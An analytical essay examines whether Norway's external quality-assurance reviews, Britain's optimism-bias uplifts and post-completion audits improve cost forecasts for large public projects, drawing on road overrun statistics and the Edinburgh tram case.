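The scheme followed a series of expensive failures in the 1980s and 1990s. A government working group reported in 1999 that 8 of the 11 projects it had studied overran. Its members disagreed about the remedy, according to *Kvalitetssikret etter alle statens regler* (2014), in which Bakke, Knudssøn and Larsen, journalists at the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, describe how they investigated the scheme. The finance ministry wanted a single procedure for every project and a reserve on top of each working budget. The other ministries wanted flexible rules and feared that agencies would spend any reserve once they had it. Most of the bodies consulted sided with the other ministries, but the government adopted the finance ministry's plan.

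Projects now go through two reviews. The first, QA1, was introduced in 2005 and takes place before the Cabinet chooses a concept, such as replacing a ferry with a bridge. The responsible ministry or agency sets out the need, compares the alternatives and analyses their costs and benefits. Outside consultants check this work, do their own cost–benefit analysis and rank the alternatives.

The second review, QA2, has applied since 2000 and comes at the end of planning, before Parliament approves the funding. Odeck, Welde and Volden (2015), in *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns*, describe how it works for roads. The road authority submits a management plan, a complete cost estimate and at least two possible contract strategies. The consultants look for weaknesses, quantify the uncertainty and recommend a budget. The authority and the consultants each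 estimate a P50, the cost that the project has a 50% chance of staying within, and a more cautious P85, which has an 85% chance.

Parliament normally approves a budget slightly below the P85, because it deducts savings that the agency could make by simplifying the project if money ran short. The agency must work to a lower target, near the P50, and needs its ministry's consent to exceed it. If the P50 is 1.0 billion Norwegian kroner (NOK) and the approved budget is 1.2 billion, the agency aims for 1.0 billion and must ask for any part of the other 200 million. This arrangement is meant to stop agencies from treating the reserve as theirs to spend.

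The finance ministry selects the consultants by competition, and no firm may review a project it has worked on. This removes the conflict of interest that the consultants had in the English tram example. *The quality assurance scheme*, a page from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), gives the current rules. Seven groups of firms hold agreements with the finance ministry, and the ministry responsible for a project orders the review in cooperation with the finance ministry. Review is compulsory for digital projects above NOK 300 million and for other projects above NOK 1 billion. The original threshold was NOK 500 million. The oil and gas sector and state-owned companies that make their own investments are exempt.

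### Results for large roads

Odeck and colleagues compared 18 road projects from before 2000 with 22 from afterwards, all large enough to have needed a review under the original rules. They measured how far the final cost was above or below the estimate, after adjusting for inflation.

| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 18 | 22 |
| Average deviation from estimate | +13.0% | −10.8% |
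| Median deviation | +6.5% | −10.8% |
| Spread (standard deviation, percentage points) | 21.5 | 17.2 |
| Largest overrun | 70.5% | 19.6% |
| Largest underrun | 22.7% | 47.0% |
| Share above estimate | 72% | 27% |
| Share below estimate | 22% | 68% |

The change in the average is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005). Odeck and colleagues concluded that review had reduced overruns but had not made the authority's estimates more accurate, because the authority had gone from underestimating costs to overestimating them.

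Their argument about accuracy compares the sizes of the two averages, 13 and 11 percent, but both measure bias. Root-mean-square error, one measure of accuracy, is the square root of the squared average plus the squared spread. By this measure, the typical error fell by a fifth, from about 25 percent before review to 20 percent after.

However, the authority could have achieved much the same improvement by raising every estimate from before 2000 by 27 percent, without knowing more about any road. The average deviation would have fallen from +13.0 to −10.8 percent and the spread from 21.5 to 17.0 points, almost exactly the figures for the reviewed roads. The spread would have narrowed because the same difference in cost is a smaller percentage of a larger estimate. The new estimates were higher, but they tracked the differences in cost between roads no more closely than the old ones had.

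So Odeck and colleagues were probably right that forecasting skill had not improved, although their comparison of averages does not establish it. The worst overrun may be an exception. Even if 27 percent had been added to every estimate for the unreviewed roads, their worst overrun would have been 35 percent, compared with 20 percent among the reviewed roads. But this compares only one road from each period.

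### Cautious budgets and padded ones

A P85 budget is supposed to be higher than the final cost 85 percent of the time, so underruns are expected. Odeck and colleagues nevertheless describe those after 2000 as systematic overestimation. If the authority's figures had been perfect P85 estimates, with normally distributed errors and the spread in the table, final costs would have averaged about 18 percent below them. They averaged 11 percent below. Six of the 22 roads cost more than estimated, when we would expect three or four with perfect P85 estimates. The sample therefore gives no sign that the budgets were too high for their purpose. It is also too small to show that they were too low, because six or more overruns would happen by chance about one time in ten.

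A bigger problem with the comparison to the earlier period is that Odeck and colleagues treat the estimates from both periods as P85 figures, which is doubtful for the older ones. The parliamentary committee report *Innstilling fra kontroll- og konstitusjonskomiteen vedrørende Riksrevisjonens undersøkelse av planlegging og oppfølging* (Stortinget, 2003) discusses an audit of road projects from the 1990s. According to the audit, planners generally gave a margin of plus or minus 10 percent around their estimates and did not say how likely the cost was to fall outside it. Bakke and colleagues also report that nobody used P50 and P85 before 2000, although budgets contained some reserve.

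The study therefore seems to compare roughly a best guess before 2000 with a deliberately cautious budget afterwards. Overruns would have become rarer even if forecasters had learned nothing. A fairer comparison would use the P50 for the later roads, which the paper does not report. If the P85 was 10 percent above the P50, final costs averaged about 2 percent below the P50. If it was 20 percent above, final costs averaged about 7 percent above the P50. Either would be a smaller bias than the 13 percent before 2000, so the central estimates may well have improved, but the published data are not enough to calculate by how much.

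The same uncertainty affects the comparison between the road authority and the consultants. Final costs averaged 11 percent below the authority's estimates and 3 percent below the consultants', although Odeck and colleagues had expected the authority to be more accurate because of its long experience. The difference was not quite statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.07). They inferred that the authority had inflated its estimates to avoid overruns.

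An agency that has to explain every overrun has a reason to pad its estimates, but the paper does not specify the level of the consultants' estimates in this comparison. An average error of 3 percent would be excellent for P50 estimates but poor for P85 estimates, which only 15 percent of projects should exceed. With the spread in the table, about 43 percent would have exceeded the consultants' figure. In that case, the authority's higher estimates were better.

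Cautious estimates tie up money even when the caution is intended. The 22 roads cost an average of NOK 154 million less than estimated, or NOK 3.4 billion in all, and Parliament could have committed some of that money to other projects sooner. Part of the overestimate comes from giving each project its own reserve. If 22 equally large projects have independent errors, savings on some will offset overruns on others, and a shared reserve about a fifth the size of the separate reserves combined would be enough 85 percent of the time. The shared reserve would have to be larger if costs rose together, as they do in a construction boom.

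### Other reforms in the same years

As a check, Odeck and colleagues looked at estimates for smaller roads, which did not need a review. If estimates had been improving everywhere, these should have improved too.

| Estimated cost (NOK) | Average deviation before | Average deviation after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 million | +10.9% | +11.4% | 36.5 | 22.3 |
| 50–100 million | +6.6% | +7.4% | 19.5 | 11.5 |
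| Above 100 million | +9.4% | −3.8% | 13.4 | 10.3 |

Average overruns changed only for the largest group, which Odeck and colleagues take as evidence that review made the difference. But that group includes roads costing between NOK 100 million and 500 million, which were also exempt from review. Odeck and colleagues say these roads improved too, and that the discipline spread because the authority estimated and tendered them in the same way as the reviewed ones. The figures do not allow a separate test of the exempt roads. The largest group also does not fully match the main sample, since its largest underrun after 2000 is 39 percent and the main sample has one of 47 percent.

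Other reforms could have had the same effect. In his reply to the parliamentary committee, the minister of transport listed a reorganisation of the road authority completed in January 2003, training for users of its estimating method, new project management software, and contracts between the national director and the regional heads. In a 2014 study of 1,045 road projects, Odeck had suggested that organisational changes might explain the smaller overruns on larger roads.

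The spread of errors also narrowed in every group, including the smallest roads. The average overrun on those roads stayed the same, so the spread there did not narrow simply because estimates were raised. Something other than outside review made the errors on small roads more consistent, and it could have had the same effect on large ones.

### Larger samples

Later studies cover more kinds of project and generally compare the final cost with the P50 or the approved budget. Knut Samset and Gro Holst Volden published the first such results in 2013, for 40 road, rail, defence, computing and building projects. Half exceeded their P50 and 20 percent exceeded the approved budget, close to the shares expected if the forecasts were accurate.

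Bakke and colleagues then assembled their own list of 86 projects reviewed between 2000 and 2008. It included the same 40, for which they got the same results, so the difference comes from the other 46. Their totals imply that more than half of those 46 exceeded the P85.

| Study | Projects | Above P50 | Above P85 or approved budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samset and Volden | 40 | 50% | 20% |
| Bakke and colleagues | 86 | 67% | 38% |
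| Odeck and colleagues (large roads) | 22 | not reported | 27% |
| Welde and Klakegg | 96 | not reported | about 25% |

Troubled projects often finish late, so early studies of finished projects can miss the worst ones. Samset rejected this explanation when the journalists put it to him. The journalists' list included unfinished projects, which was a weakness because they had to use forecasts of those projects' final costs.

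By 2022, more of the slow projects should have finished. Welde and Klakegg (2022), in *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance*, found overruns in about a quarter of 96 projects, or roughly 24. With true P85 budgets, which have an 85% chance of being enough, about 14 would be expected to overrun. Parliament's deductions from the P85 explain some of the difference. Even so, the budgets look slightly too low, which is hard to reconcile with widespread padding.

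*Construction cost performance under quality-gated framework* covers 110 Norwegian road projects. It reports that cost deviations generally decreased after the scheme began and that costs grew by an average of 5 percent. Berg and Nyhus (2024) also examine cost performance in *External quality assurance of cost estimates in major public projects*.

None of these results shows how the same projects would have fared without review. Bakke and colleagues tried to build a baseline from annual reports and state budgets of the 1990s. They found that 66 percent of large road, rail and building projects had overrun, compared with 65 percent in the same sectors under the scheme. They acknowledged that the figures were not directly comparable, and Samset objected to comparing the old projects with the new ones at all.

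The 65 percent is evidently the share of projects that exceeded their P50, since only 38 percent of the whole list exceeded the P85. Old budgets included a reserve, so comparing them with a P50 makes the scheme look less effective than it is, while comparing them with a P85, as Odeck and colleagues did, makes it look more effective. The effect on overruns probably lies between the large drop found in one study and the lack of change found in the other.

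### How independent are the reviewers?

The rule against reviewing one's own work applies only to single projects, and the firms still have other ties to the agencies. Bakke and colleagues found that consultancies with review contracts were also writing more and more concept appraisals for agencies. The agencies said the requirements had become so demanding that they preferred to hire people who knew what would pass. The journalists found no firm that had reviewed its own appraisal, but they heard of one that had lost a competition to write an appraisal and then reviewed the winner's very critically.

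Research on the scheme involves similar ties. Statsbygg, the state's building agency, hired Menon and two partner firms, which held a review contract at the time, to study how costs grew between the two reviews. NTNU's Concept programme, which has produced much of the evidence on the scheme, received NOK 85 million from the finance ministry between 2002 and 2014, and some of its researchers were paid to write reviews until 2004. Concept also funded the study by Odeck and colleagues. The journalists reproduced the figures for the 40 projects, which is reassuring about the data, but few people without such ties have studied the scheme.

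A sponsor can also satisfy a reviewer without providing better information. QA1 requires several alternatives, and in 2012 the road administration told its ministry that it was making up routes to meet this requirement. The preferred option can look better against an invented alternative than it would against a realistic one.

Slow reviews can also make a forecast less accurate. Bakke and colleagues checked the timing of 245 reviews and found that 37 percent had taken more than six months. Among QA1 reviews, the share was 70 percent. Agency staff told them that assumptions could go out of date during a long review, so a finished building might be too small. NTNU now puts the normal time for a QA2 review at two to five months.

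### Cost growth before the reviewed estimate

The studies above measure overruns against the budget that Parliament approved after QA2. By then, the Cabinet has already chosen the concept, using a rougher estimate. Suppose the Cabinet chooses a road estimated at NOK 2.0 billion, planners add a longer tunnel and another junction, and Parliament approves 3.0 billion. If the road then costs 2.8 billion, it counts as 7 percent under budget, although it costs 40 percent more than the estimate the Cabinet used.

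One reform of the period would have moved cost growth to this earlier stage without making any road cheaper. The audit of 1990s projects found that extensive redesign was a main cause of overruns. Some of the redesign had been requested by municipalities, which approve the detailed plans for roads but do not pay for them. The transport ministry responded by insisting that the municipality adopt a plan, and the authority base its estimate on that plan, before any project went to Parliament. A municipality can still demand a longer tunnel, but the estimate now includes the cost of the tunnel before Parliament sees it.

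That gives Parliament a more realistic figure to vote on, but it does less to improve the choice of concept. *Governance regimes for large transport infrastructure investment projects*, a comparison of Norway and Sweden, cites a 2017 study in which Morten Welde and James Odeck found substantial cost increases during planning. Such increases don't count as overruns, but they mean that the Cabinet may have rejected an alternative that would have been cheaper. By QA2, the other alternatives are no longer under consideration and much of the planning money has been spent.

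In 2017 the finance ministry tried to control this growth too, and agencies must now set a cost target for the planning phase and log every decision that changes the project's content or cost. Welde, Aass and Haaskjold published the first empirical study of the rule, *Kostnadskontroll i prosjekters tidligfase*, in June 2025. They examined 20 road, rail, computing and building projects and interviewed 12 people. At the end of planning, estimates were on average 3 percent above target, with errors spread evenly above and below it. Earlier studies had found that estimates grew by several tens of percent in this phase, even in projects that had passed QA1.

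Welde and colleagues concluded that the rule had improved cost control and that the deviations would probably have been much larger without it. The contrast with earlier projects makes that plausible, but they had no comparison group. The 3 percent also excludes any cost growth before agencies set the target, which they do some time after the Cabinet has chosen a concept. In transport, they wait until the municipality has approved its general plan for the route. Welde and colleagues recommend studying this earlier growth.

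A project can also meet its target without having been forecast well, because planners can change the project to fit. About 75 percent of the changes recorded in the logs raised costs and 18 percent lowered them. Most of the increases came from working out the project in more detail, while the most important source of savings was deliberate changes to scope and design, including cuts. A cut may remove waste or something that users needed. Welde and colleagues had no data on benefits, and some interviewees worried that focusing on construction cost meant neglecting benefits and lifetime costs.

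Many interviewees nevertheless said that the rule had made agencies take more responsibility and define projects earlier. The logs often omitted who had made a decision, when, or what it cost, which makes it difficult to trace a cost increase to anyone. *External quality assurance of defence investment projects*, from Norway's defence research institute (FFI), reports that reviewers found similar weaknesses in the armed forces' change logs, as well as shortcomings in contract strategies and plans for realising benefits. It recommends that the defence sector document the assumptions behind its cost estimates more explicitly.

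### Reviewing the benefits

QA1 covers benefits as well as costs, but researchers have not compared reviewed benefit forecasts with results as they have with cost forecasts. In 2017, Volden and Samset reviewed 20 evaluations of finished projects and found that most projects had met their budgets and schedules. The projects scored lowest on benefits relative to costs, and railways did worse than roads. These scores measure how worthwhile the projects were, not whether the original forecasts were accurate.

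Reviewers can check costs against earlier contracts, but benefits often depend on assumptions that they cannot check this way. The Norwegian coastal administration wanted six large tugs to rescue drifting ships, at a cost of NOK 1.7 billion. Consultants concluded in their QA1 review that cleaning up after a shipwreck would be cheaper. They assumed the affected areas would recover within 20 years, citing the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. A marine scientist who had studied that spill told Bakke and colleagues that oil remained on the beaches and some species had not recovered, but the consultants stood by their conclusion.

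The consultants also needed to estimate how much Norwegians would pay to avoid a spill. They had two studies, neither about tugs, whose estimates ranged from NOK 400 to 5,000 per person. An independent reviewer isn't committed to the sponsor's assumptions, but with so little evidence, the reviewer's forecast can be as uncertain as the sponsor's.

The result of a review can depend on the calculation rules, as it did for a planned bridge over the Bjørnafjord. An economist at a transport research institute found the bridge worthwhile when he analysed it for a QA1 review. About a year later, in a report for a seamen's union, he found that it was not worthwhile. He had not revised the review, and he told the journalists that both answers were correct but that the second was more correct because the calculation rules had changed in between.

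### Norway and Sweden

Sweden has a similar planning process but no counterpart to QA2, and its finance ministry does not act as gatekeeper. The Swedish Transport Administration prepares the estimates and checks most of them internally, sometimes with hired consultants. A separate government agency, Transport Analysis, reviews the cost–benefit calculations and methods.

The Transport Administration estimates a range of possible costs using a technique called successive calculation, which its predecessors applied to more than 300 projects in the plan for 2010 to 2021. A Swedish study from 2011 found that the resulting ranges were considerably narrower than the variation in actual costs. Costs should exceed a budget set at the P85 only 15 percent of the time, but they would exceed a P85 taken from these ranges more often, so adopting probabilistic methods is not enough to make budgets reliable.

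Sweden lacks the records needed to tell whether its forecasts are less accurate than Norway's. Its national audit office has criticised the absence of a formal benchmark for assessing final costs. Norway's reviews create one because Parliament's budget and the consultants' estimates remain on file, which makes it possible to measure forecast accuracy even if the reviews don't improve it.

*Governance regimes for large transport infrastructure investment projects* concludes that Norway avoids overruns largely by anticipating cost growth and setting larger budgets. That fits the calculation for the 40 roads, in which adding 27 percent to the old estimates reproduced the results. A finance ministry could add a similar margin without hiring reviewers, as Britain has done with its standard uplifts.

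Neither country's process stops projects that politicians strongly want. Swedish governments have promoted high-speed rail despite its poor results in cost–benefit analysis. In Norway, national and local politicians negotiate packages of transport projects for the big cities, including one of about NOK 100 billion for the Oslo area. Each large project in a package still goes through review, but by then several levels of government have committed to it.

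The political setting may also limit how far the Norwegian results apply elsewhere. A 2015 study of road plans in Norway and Sweden found that neither costs nor benefits seemed to influence which projects Norway selected, while the ratio of benefits to costs had some influence in Sweden. If a low estimate does little to win approval, a Norwegian road planner gains little by understating costs. That may be one reason overruns there averaged only about 10 percent, well below the figures in many other countries. Reviewers would have a harder task where sponsors compete for money on the basis of their forecasts.

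## Do standard corrections for optimism work once sponsors expect them?

Instead of commissioning a review of every project, an approver can add a standard percentage, called an uplift, to every cost estimate. Britain has done this for large transport projects since 2004. An uplift based on past overruns removes most of the bias as long as sponsors keep estimating as they did before. But sponsors know the uplift is coming and have reason to avoid it. The sponsor of a tram line in Edinburgh argued its uplift down from 44 percent to zero in less than two years.

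### How reference class forecasting works

Forecasters usually estimate a project's cost from its own details, such as quantities, prices and known risks. Psychologists call this the inside view. Reference class forecasting takes the outside view, which starts from the results of similar finished projects. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out three steps:

1. Choose a reference class of finished projects, large enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new one.
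2. Work out how far the actual costs in that class departed from the estimates.
3. Place the new project within that range and adjust its estimate.

The costs of the earlier projects already include the effects of bad ground, late design changes and other surprises, so the forecaster doesn't try to predict which problems the new project will have.

For the British transport uplifts, the reference class for roads had 172 finished projects. Half of them overran by no more than 15 percent, and 80 percent by no more than 32 percent. If the sponsor of a new road estimates £100 million and the approver accepts a 50 percent risk of an overrun, the budget becomes £115 million. If the approver accepts only a 20 percent risk, it becomes £132 million. Rail needs larger corrections, of 40 and 57 percent, so a £300 million metro becomes £420 million or £471 million. (The paper prints £504 million for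 the second figure, which is the budget for a 10 percent risk.)

An investor with many projects, whose savings and overruns can offset one another, needs to budget for the average overrun, which the Department for Transport now uses. Flyvbjerg recommends the 50 percent level for such an investor, which is the median overrun. In his data on roads, the median was 15 percent, but the average was 20 percent because a few roads had very large overruns. A ministry that added 15 percent to the estimate for every road would keep about half of them within budget and still run about 5 percent short overall.

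### The current British rules

The Green Book is the UK finance ministry's guide to appraising public spending. After a review in 2025, HM Treasury issued a new edition in February 2026 that is 40 percent shorter, according to *Treasury unveils streamlined Green Book guidance* (Dunton, 2026). The new edition, *The Green Book 2026* (HM Treasury, 2026), keeps the correction for optimism. It tells departments to raise their estimates of cost and duration and lower their estimates of benefits at the start of an appraisal, by percentages based on their own past errors.

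A department with no such record can use generic values, which come from a 2002 review of 50 projects by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald. The values listed in 2003 ran from 24 percent for standard buildings to 200 percent for equipment and software. The 200 percent figure was the top of a range that started at 10 percent, though Nieto-Rodriguez reads it as an instruction to triple the estimate. Sponsors start at the top of the range and reduce the percentage as they deal with the risks.

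Transport has its own uplifts, which depend on how far planning has advanced. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) gives these figures, in force since July 2021:

| Type of project | First business case | Outline business case | Full business case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 46% | 23% | 20% |
| Rail | 56% | 33% | 30% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 55% | 32% | 28% |
| Buildings | 70% | 48% | 44% |
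| IT | 69% | 50% | 42% |

The uplifts come from a 2020 study by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, which added data on earlier planning stages and on delays, benefits and running costs. For roads at the outline stage, the average overrun is 23 percent. About 40 percent of projects exceed that average, and a quarter overrun by more than 44 percent. The Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* (2026), which lists the updates that follow from the new Green Book, does not change the uplifts.

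The transport uplift affects the decision more than it affects the budget. Sponsors add it in the economic case, where they compare costs with benefits. To set the budget's reserve, the Department prefers a quantified risk assessment, an inside view in which the sponsor lists the project's risks, gives each a probability and a cost, and calculates a range for the total. The Treasury, by contrast, counts whatever remains of the uplift as part of the reserve.

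### How a sponsor can defeat an uplift

A sponsor can look for a more favourable reference class. Under the generic values, a tram is non-standard civil engineering, and its uplift starts at 66 percent. If the sponsor can have the same tram classed as standard civil engineering, the uplift starts at 44 percent, which lowers the adjusted estimate for a £100 million scheme from £166 million to £144 million.

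The sponsor can also argue for a smaller uplift because it has already dealt with the risks. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) shows the official method. A £100 million project starts with an uplift of £66 million. Its planners identify a risk that would add £30 million and spend £10 million to prevent it. The uplift falls to £36 million, and the total, including the £10 million, falls from £166 million to £146 million. Preventing a second risk of the same kind would reduce the total to £126 million.

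The calculation deducts the full £30 million however unlikely the risk was. If the risk had a 20 percent chance, preventing it would lower the expected cost by only £6 million, which is less than the prevention cost. A sponsor can therefore gain by listing large, improbable risks and reporting them as prevented. Managers of the reference-class projects also worked to prevent risks, and their projects overran anyway. Only better management than theirs justifies a lower uplift, and a sponsor can rarely prove before construction starts that its management is better.

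The Department for Transport asks for evidence and makes the final decision on the uplift. It generally expects the uplift to be at least the figure for the next planning stage. For a road at the first stage, that rule gives a minimum of 23 percent, but the Department's example gives 46 percent, so the minimum is open to dispute.

A sponsor can avoid both arguments by lowering the base estimate, to which the approver adds the uplift. Suppose the honest estimate for a road is £100 million and the sponsor believes that the approver will reject anything higher. The sponsor expects an uplift of 32 percent, so it submits £76 million, which the uplift raises to about £100 million. If the road then costs £120 million, it has overrun its base estimate by 58 percent instead of 20 percent. If the approver responds by raising the uplift, the next sponsor has a reason to submit an even lower estimate.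 Lowering the base estimate is easiest early on, because a sponsor has less freedom to choose prices once contractors have bid, although it can still leave items out.

If British sponsors had widely done this, overruns against the base estimate should have grown. Between the older and newer data, the average overrun against the base estimate at final approval stayed at 20 percent for roads and fell from 45 to 30 percent for rail. This is somewhat reassuring, but the newer data include projects from other countries, whose sponsors were not subject to the British uplift.

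### The Edinburgh tram

Transport Initiatives Edinburgh (TIE), a company owned by the city council, sponsored the tram. The Scottish Government eventually offered up to £500 million and the council £45 million. Much of what follows comes from Flyvbjerg and Budzier's *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), which the public inquiry commissioned. Flyvbjerg had helped devise the transport uplifts that TIE neglected, so he was not a disinterested judge of the company, but most of the figures come from the project's own documents.

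In October 2004, the Scottish Parliament's consultants, Arup, warned that one of the planned lines could cost more than TIE had estimated. TIE had added 25 percent for risk and optimism to a base cost of £255 million, for a total of about £320 million. Using the new rail uplifts, Arup calculated that a budget of £357 million would have a 50 percent risk of an overrun, and a budget of £400 million a 20 percent risk. Arup thought even these figures were probably low because planning was at such an early stage.

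In a draft business case of May 2005, TIE classed the tram as standard civil engineering. It argued that the data for non-standard projects did not reflect Britain's 40 years of experience with light rail. But the standard class in the Mott MacDonald review contained only three projects, all roads. TIE did not use the class of 46 rail projects that the Department for Transport had published the year before.

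TIE then cut the starting uplift from 44 percent to 24 percent, citing progress in managing all 237 risks it had identified, though it had not yet shown that it could prevent them. It said it was more than 95 percent certain to stay within the available funding, which was 54 percent above the base estimate. One in five of the earlier rail projects had overrun by more than 57 percent, so the risk of exceeding the funding was at least four times what TIE claimed.

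The allowance shrank again in later drafts for the main line, from the airport to Newhaven:

| Date | Total cost | Allowance included |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | £484 million | 24% for risk and optimism |
| 2006 | £500 million | 12% for risk, nothing for optimism |
| 2007 | £498 million | 15% for risk, nothing for optimism |
| Final cost, shorter line | £776 million | |

The total barely changed because the base estimate grew as the allowance shrank, so TIE had in effect used up much of its protection against overruns before construction began. If the 24 percent applied to all costs, the base was about £390 million in 2005. By 2007 it was £449 million, an increase of 15 percent. According to a December 2006 appraisal report, rising costs had reduced the allowance from 16 to 12 percent. The later 15 percent allowance applied only to construction costs and came to 11 percent of the whole base.

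TIE dropped the optimism uplift in 2006 with the agreement of Transport Scotland, the government's transport agency. The guidance called for the average result of the risk assessment plus 6 percent of the total. TIE proposed to budget at the P90 instead, the cost it had a 90 percent chance of staying within, and said that this was the more cautious figure. Flyvbjerg and Budzier checked that claim against TIE's risk assessment of December 2007, which also covered a planned branch line:

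- The base cost was £528.4 million, and the average risk added £38.6 million.
- Six percent of the sum was £34.0 million, so the guidance called for an allowance of £72.6 million.
- The P90 allowance was only £51.6 million.

Even with the 3 percent that applied to standard civil engineering, the guidance would have required £55.6 million. TIE's P90 was about 10 percent above the base cost, whereas a P90 based on earlier rail projects would have been nearly 70 percent above it. A P90 is cautious only if the range it comes from is wide enough, and TIE had built its range from its own list of risks.

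Transport Scotland told TIE that the 12 percent allowance looked optimistic. TIE and its partners replied that their contracts gave the project a different risk profile from a traditionally procured railway. TIE expected almost no optimism bias to remain by the time it awarded the contracts. The Mott MacDonald review, which TIE relied on for its uplift, had attributed only 2 percent of the bias in such projects to procurement.

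A dispute with the construction consortium broke out in February 2009. The tram opened in May 2014, three years late, and stopped in the city centre instead of continuing to Newhaven. Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the cost overrun on this shortened line at 52 percent after adjusting for inflation.

TIE avoided the uplift, but that explains little of this overrun. If it had followed the guidance in 2007, its allowance would have risen by only £21 million, to 14 percent of the base cost. The guidance assumed that most optimism bias had disappeared by the full business case, but the rail uplifts were based on overruns measured from that same stage. Flyvbjerg and Budzier call the 6 percent uplift too low. They also judge TIE's methods typical of the time, and outside reviewers had endorsed those methods.

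The full rail uplifts of 40 and 57 percent would have raised the 2007 estimate for the main line to £629 million and £705 million, and today's 30 percent uplift would have raised it to £584 million. All three exceed the £545 million of funding on offer, so with any of them the approvers would have had to find more money, shorten the line or cancel it before signing the contracts. None would have covered the final cost, part of which was inflation during the delay.

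### When companies discount every forecast

A company's investment committee can correct for exaggeration informally by discounting every forecast it receives. Suppose sponsors usually overstate benefits by 30 percent, so the committee divides every forecast by 1.3. If a sponsor honestly reports that a project is worth 100, the committee will value it at only 77, so that sponsor will learn to claim 130. Once everyone does so, the exaggeration no longer misleads the committee on average, but the committee will undervalue the project of any sponsor who stops exaggerating.

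The discount also does not correct the ranking of projects if some sponsors exaggerate more than others. The committee values a project worth 100 at 85 if its sponsor exaggerates by 10 percent. It values a project worth 80 at 98 if its sponsor exaggerates by 60 percent, so it funds the worse project.

Some approvers might instead raise the return they require. Suppose a company needs 12 percent a year but asks for 15 percent because it expects sponsors to overstate benefits by a quarter. It would then reject a project that will earn 14 percent if the sponsor forecasts honestly, and approve one that will earn 11 percent if the sponsor claims 15.4 percent.

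A higher required return also penalises distant benefits, whether or not anybody has exaggerated them. Raising the discount rate from 8 to 15 percent cuts the present value of a benefit three years away by 17 percent, and that of a benefit 20 years away by 72 percent. Sponsors of long-lived projects would need to exaggerate far more than sponsors of short ones to win approval, even if their forecasts had been at least as honest.

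The European insurer that Nieto-Rodriguez visited made no such correction openly. After the committee approved the new software, the finance director told him that "nobody in that room believed the benefits number" and that everybody needed it. The members had questioned the costs closely but apparently discounted the benefits in private, so the company had no lower figure on record to judge the results against. An unspoken discount is worse than a published uplift because nobody can check whether it was the right size.

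### More accuracy or larger budgets?

An uplift can make forecasts more accurate even though it adds no information about a particular project. The table applies the 2004 uplifts to projects with a base estimate of £100 million, using the average overruns and spreads that Flyvbjerg reports for roads and rail. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, the measure used earlier for Norwegian roads.

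| Accepted risk of overrun | Road uplift | Typical error, road (£m) | Rail uplift | Typical error, rail (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uplift | 0% | 36 | 0% | 59 |
| 50% | 15% | 30 | 40% | 39 |
| 20% | 32% | 32 | 57% | 40 |
| 10% | 45% | 39 | 68% | 45 |

A moderate uplift reduces the typical error by about a sixth for roads and a third for rail, because it removes most of the bias. A larger uplift makes overruns rarer still but the forecasts less accurate. For roads, forecasts with the most cautious uplift are further from the actual cost than forecasts with no uplift. Most of the remaining error comes from differences between projects, which a single percentage cannot account for.

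These figures assume that new projects resemble the old ones and that sponsors do not change how they estimate. Tests on other projects also favour reference class forecasting. The Department for Transport summarises a study of 420 building projects in Turkey, in which the method improved accuracy and worked best in the early stages of planning. In another study of 56 projects, it outperformed computer simulation of risks and a common technique for tracking progress. A third study found that it could reduce forecasting errors for hydroelectric dams.

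All of these compare forecasting methods, not British projects before and after sponsors learned to expect an uplift, so they can't show how much of the gain remains when sponsors respond. Oxford Global Projects also reported that the method raises the chance of finishing on time and on budget, but a larger budget alone would do that, as it largely did for Norway's roads. Flyvbjerg chaired the consultancy at the time of his Edinburgh report, so he has an interest in the method's success.

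Flyvbjerg expects honest optimists to welcome the method, but he doesn't expect cities competing for money to do so. A compulsory uplift puts a realistic city at less of a disadvantage because it raises every competitor's cost estimate, but the city that finds the best way around the uplift still wins the money.

### Does a larger budget get spent?

Flyvbjerg repeats a builders' saying that reserves get spent because they are there. Suppose a road has a base estimate of £100 million, and an uplift raises its budget to £132 million. The road could be built for £115 million, but its managers and contractors spend the whole budget. Taxpayers lose £17 million, yet the forecast looks perfectly accurate. The road then enters the next reference class with a 32 percent overrun against its base estimate, which helps to justify a large uplift for the next road.

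The usual remedy is to withhold the contingency reserve from the people who would spend it. HM Treasury says departments should typically not give the reserve to the project, because the government covers its own risks. Norway also holds back part of the approved budget. Most large roads there cost less than estimated, so agencies evidently did not spend all they could have requested.

Withholding the money also causes problems. In six case studies that included Crossrail and Heathrow, the Infrastructure Risk Group found in 2013 that difficult procedures for releasing funds encouraged excessive contingencies. It also found that managers had less reason to prevent risks when they had to return unused risk money before the project was finished. Managers who expect trouble getting money from the central reserve can hide a reserve of their own in the base estimate, and the approver will then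 add the standard uplift to that as well.

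## Does auditing finished projects improve later forecasts?

A post-completion audit compares a finished project's results with the forecasts in its business case. Without such comparisons, nobody could calculate an uplift or punish a sponsor for a false forecast. The best evidence that audits help comes from US public transport, where forecasts improved after the federal government began to publish these comparisons. However, part of that improvement comes from a change in what the government measured. Most managers in large companies say they learn from audits, but few researchers have checked whether audits improve company forecasts.

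### How an audit works

An auditor first has to choose which version of the forecast to audit, because sponsors revise their figures and the choice can decide the result. The sponsor of the Mid-Jordan light rail extension in Salt Lake City first estimated its cost at $354 million, according to the *Contractor Performance Assessment Report* (2007) by the Federal Transit Administration (FTA), which funds large public transport projects in the United States. The FTA's project overseers thought this figure was too low. The sponsor raised it to $384 million, and then to $473 million after adding ten rail vehicles and ten buses.

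The Federal Transit Administration announced that it would measure from the first figure, but its *Predicted Versus Actual Impacts of Capital Investment Grants Projects* (2021) lists $522 million as the estimate at the same planning stage. The line cost $510 million, which is 44 percent over the first figure but 2 percent under the second.

Next, the auditor chooses when to measure the results. Construction costs are known soon after opening, but the FTA counts passengers about two years later because people take time to change their travel habits. A factory may need ten years to earn back its cost. An auditor who waits that long will have complete results, but too late to inform most of the decisions they could have helped with.

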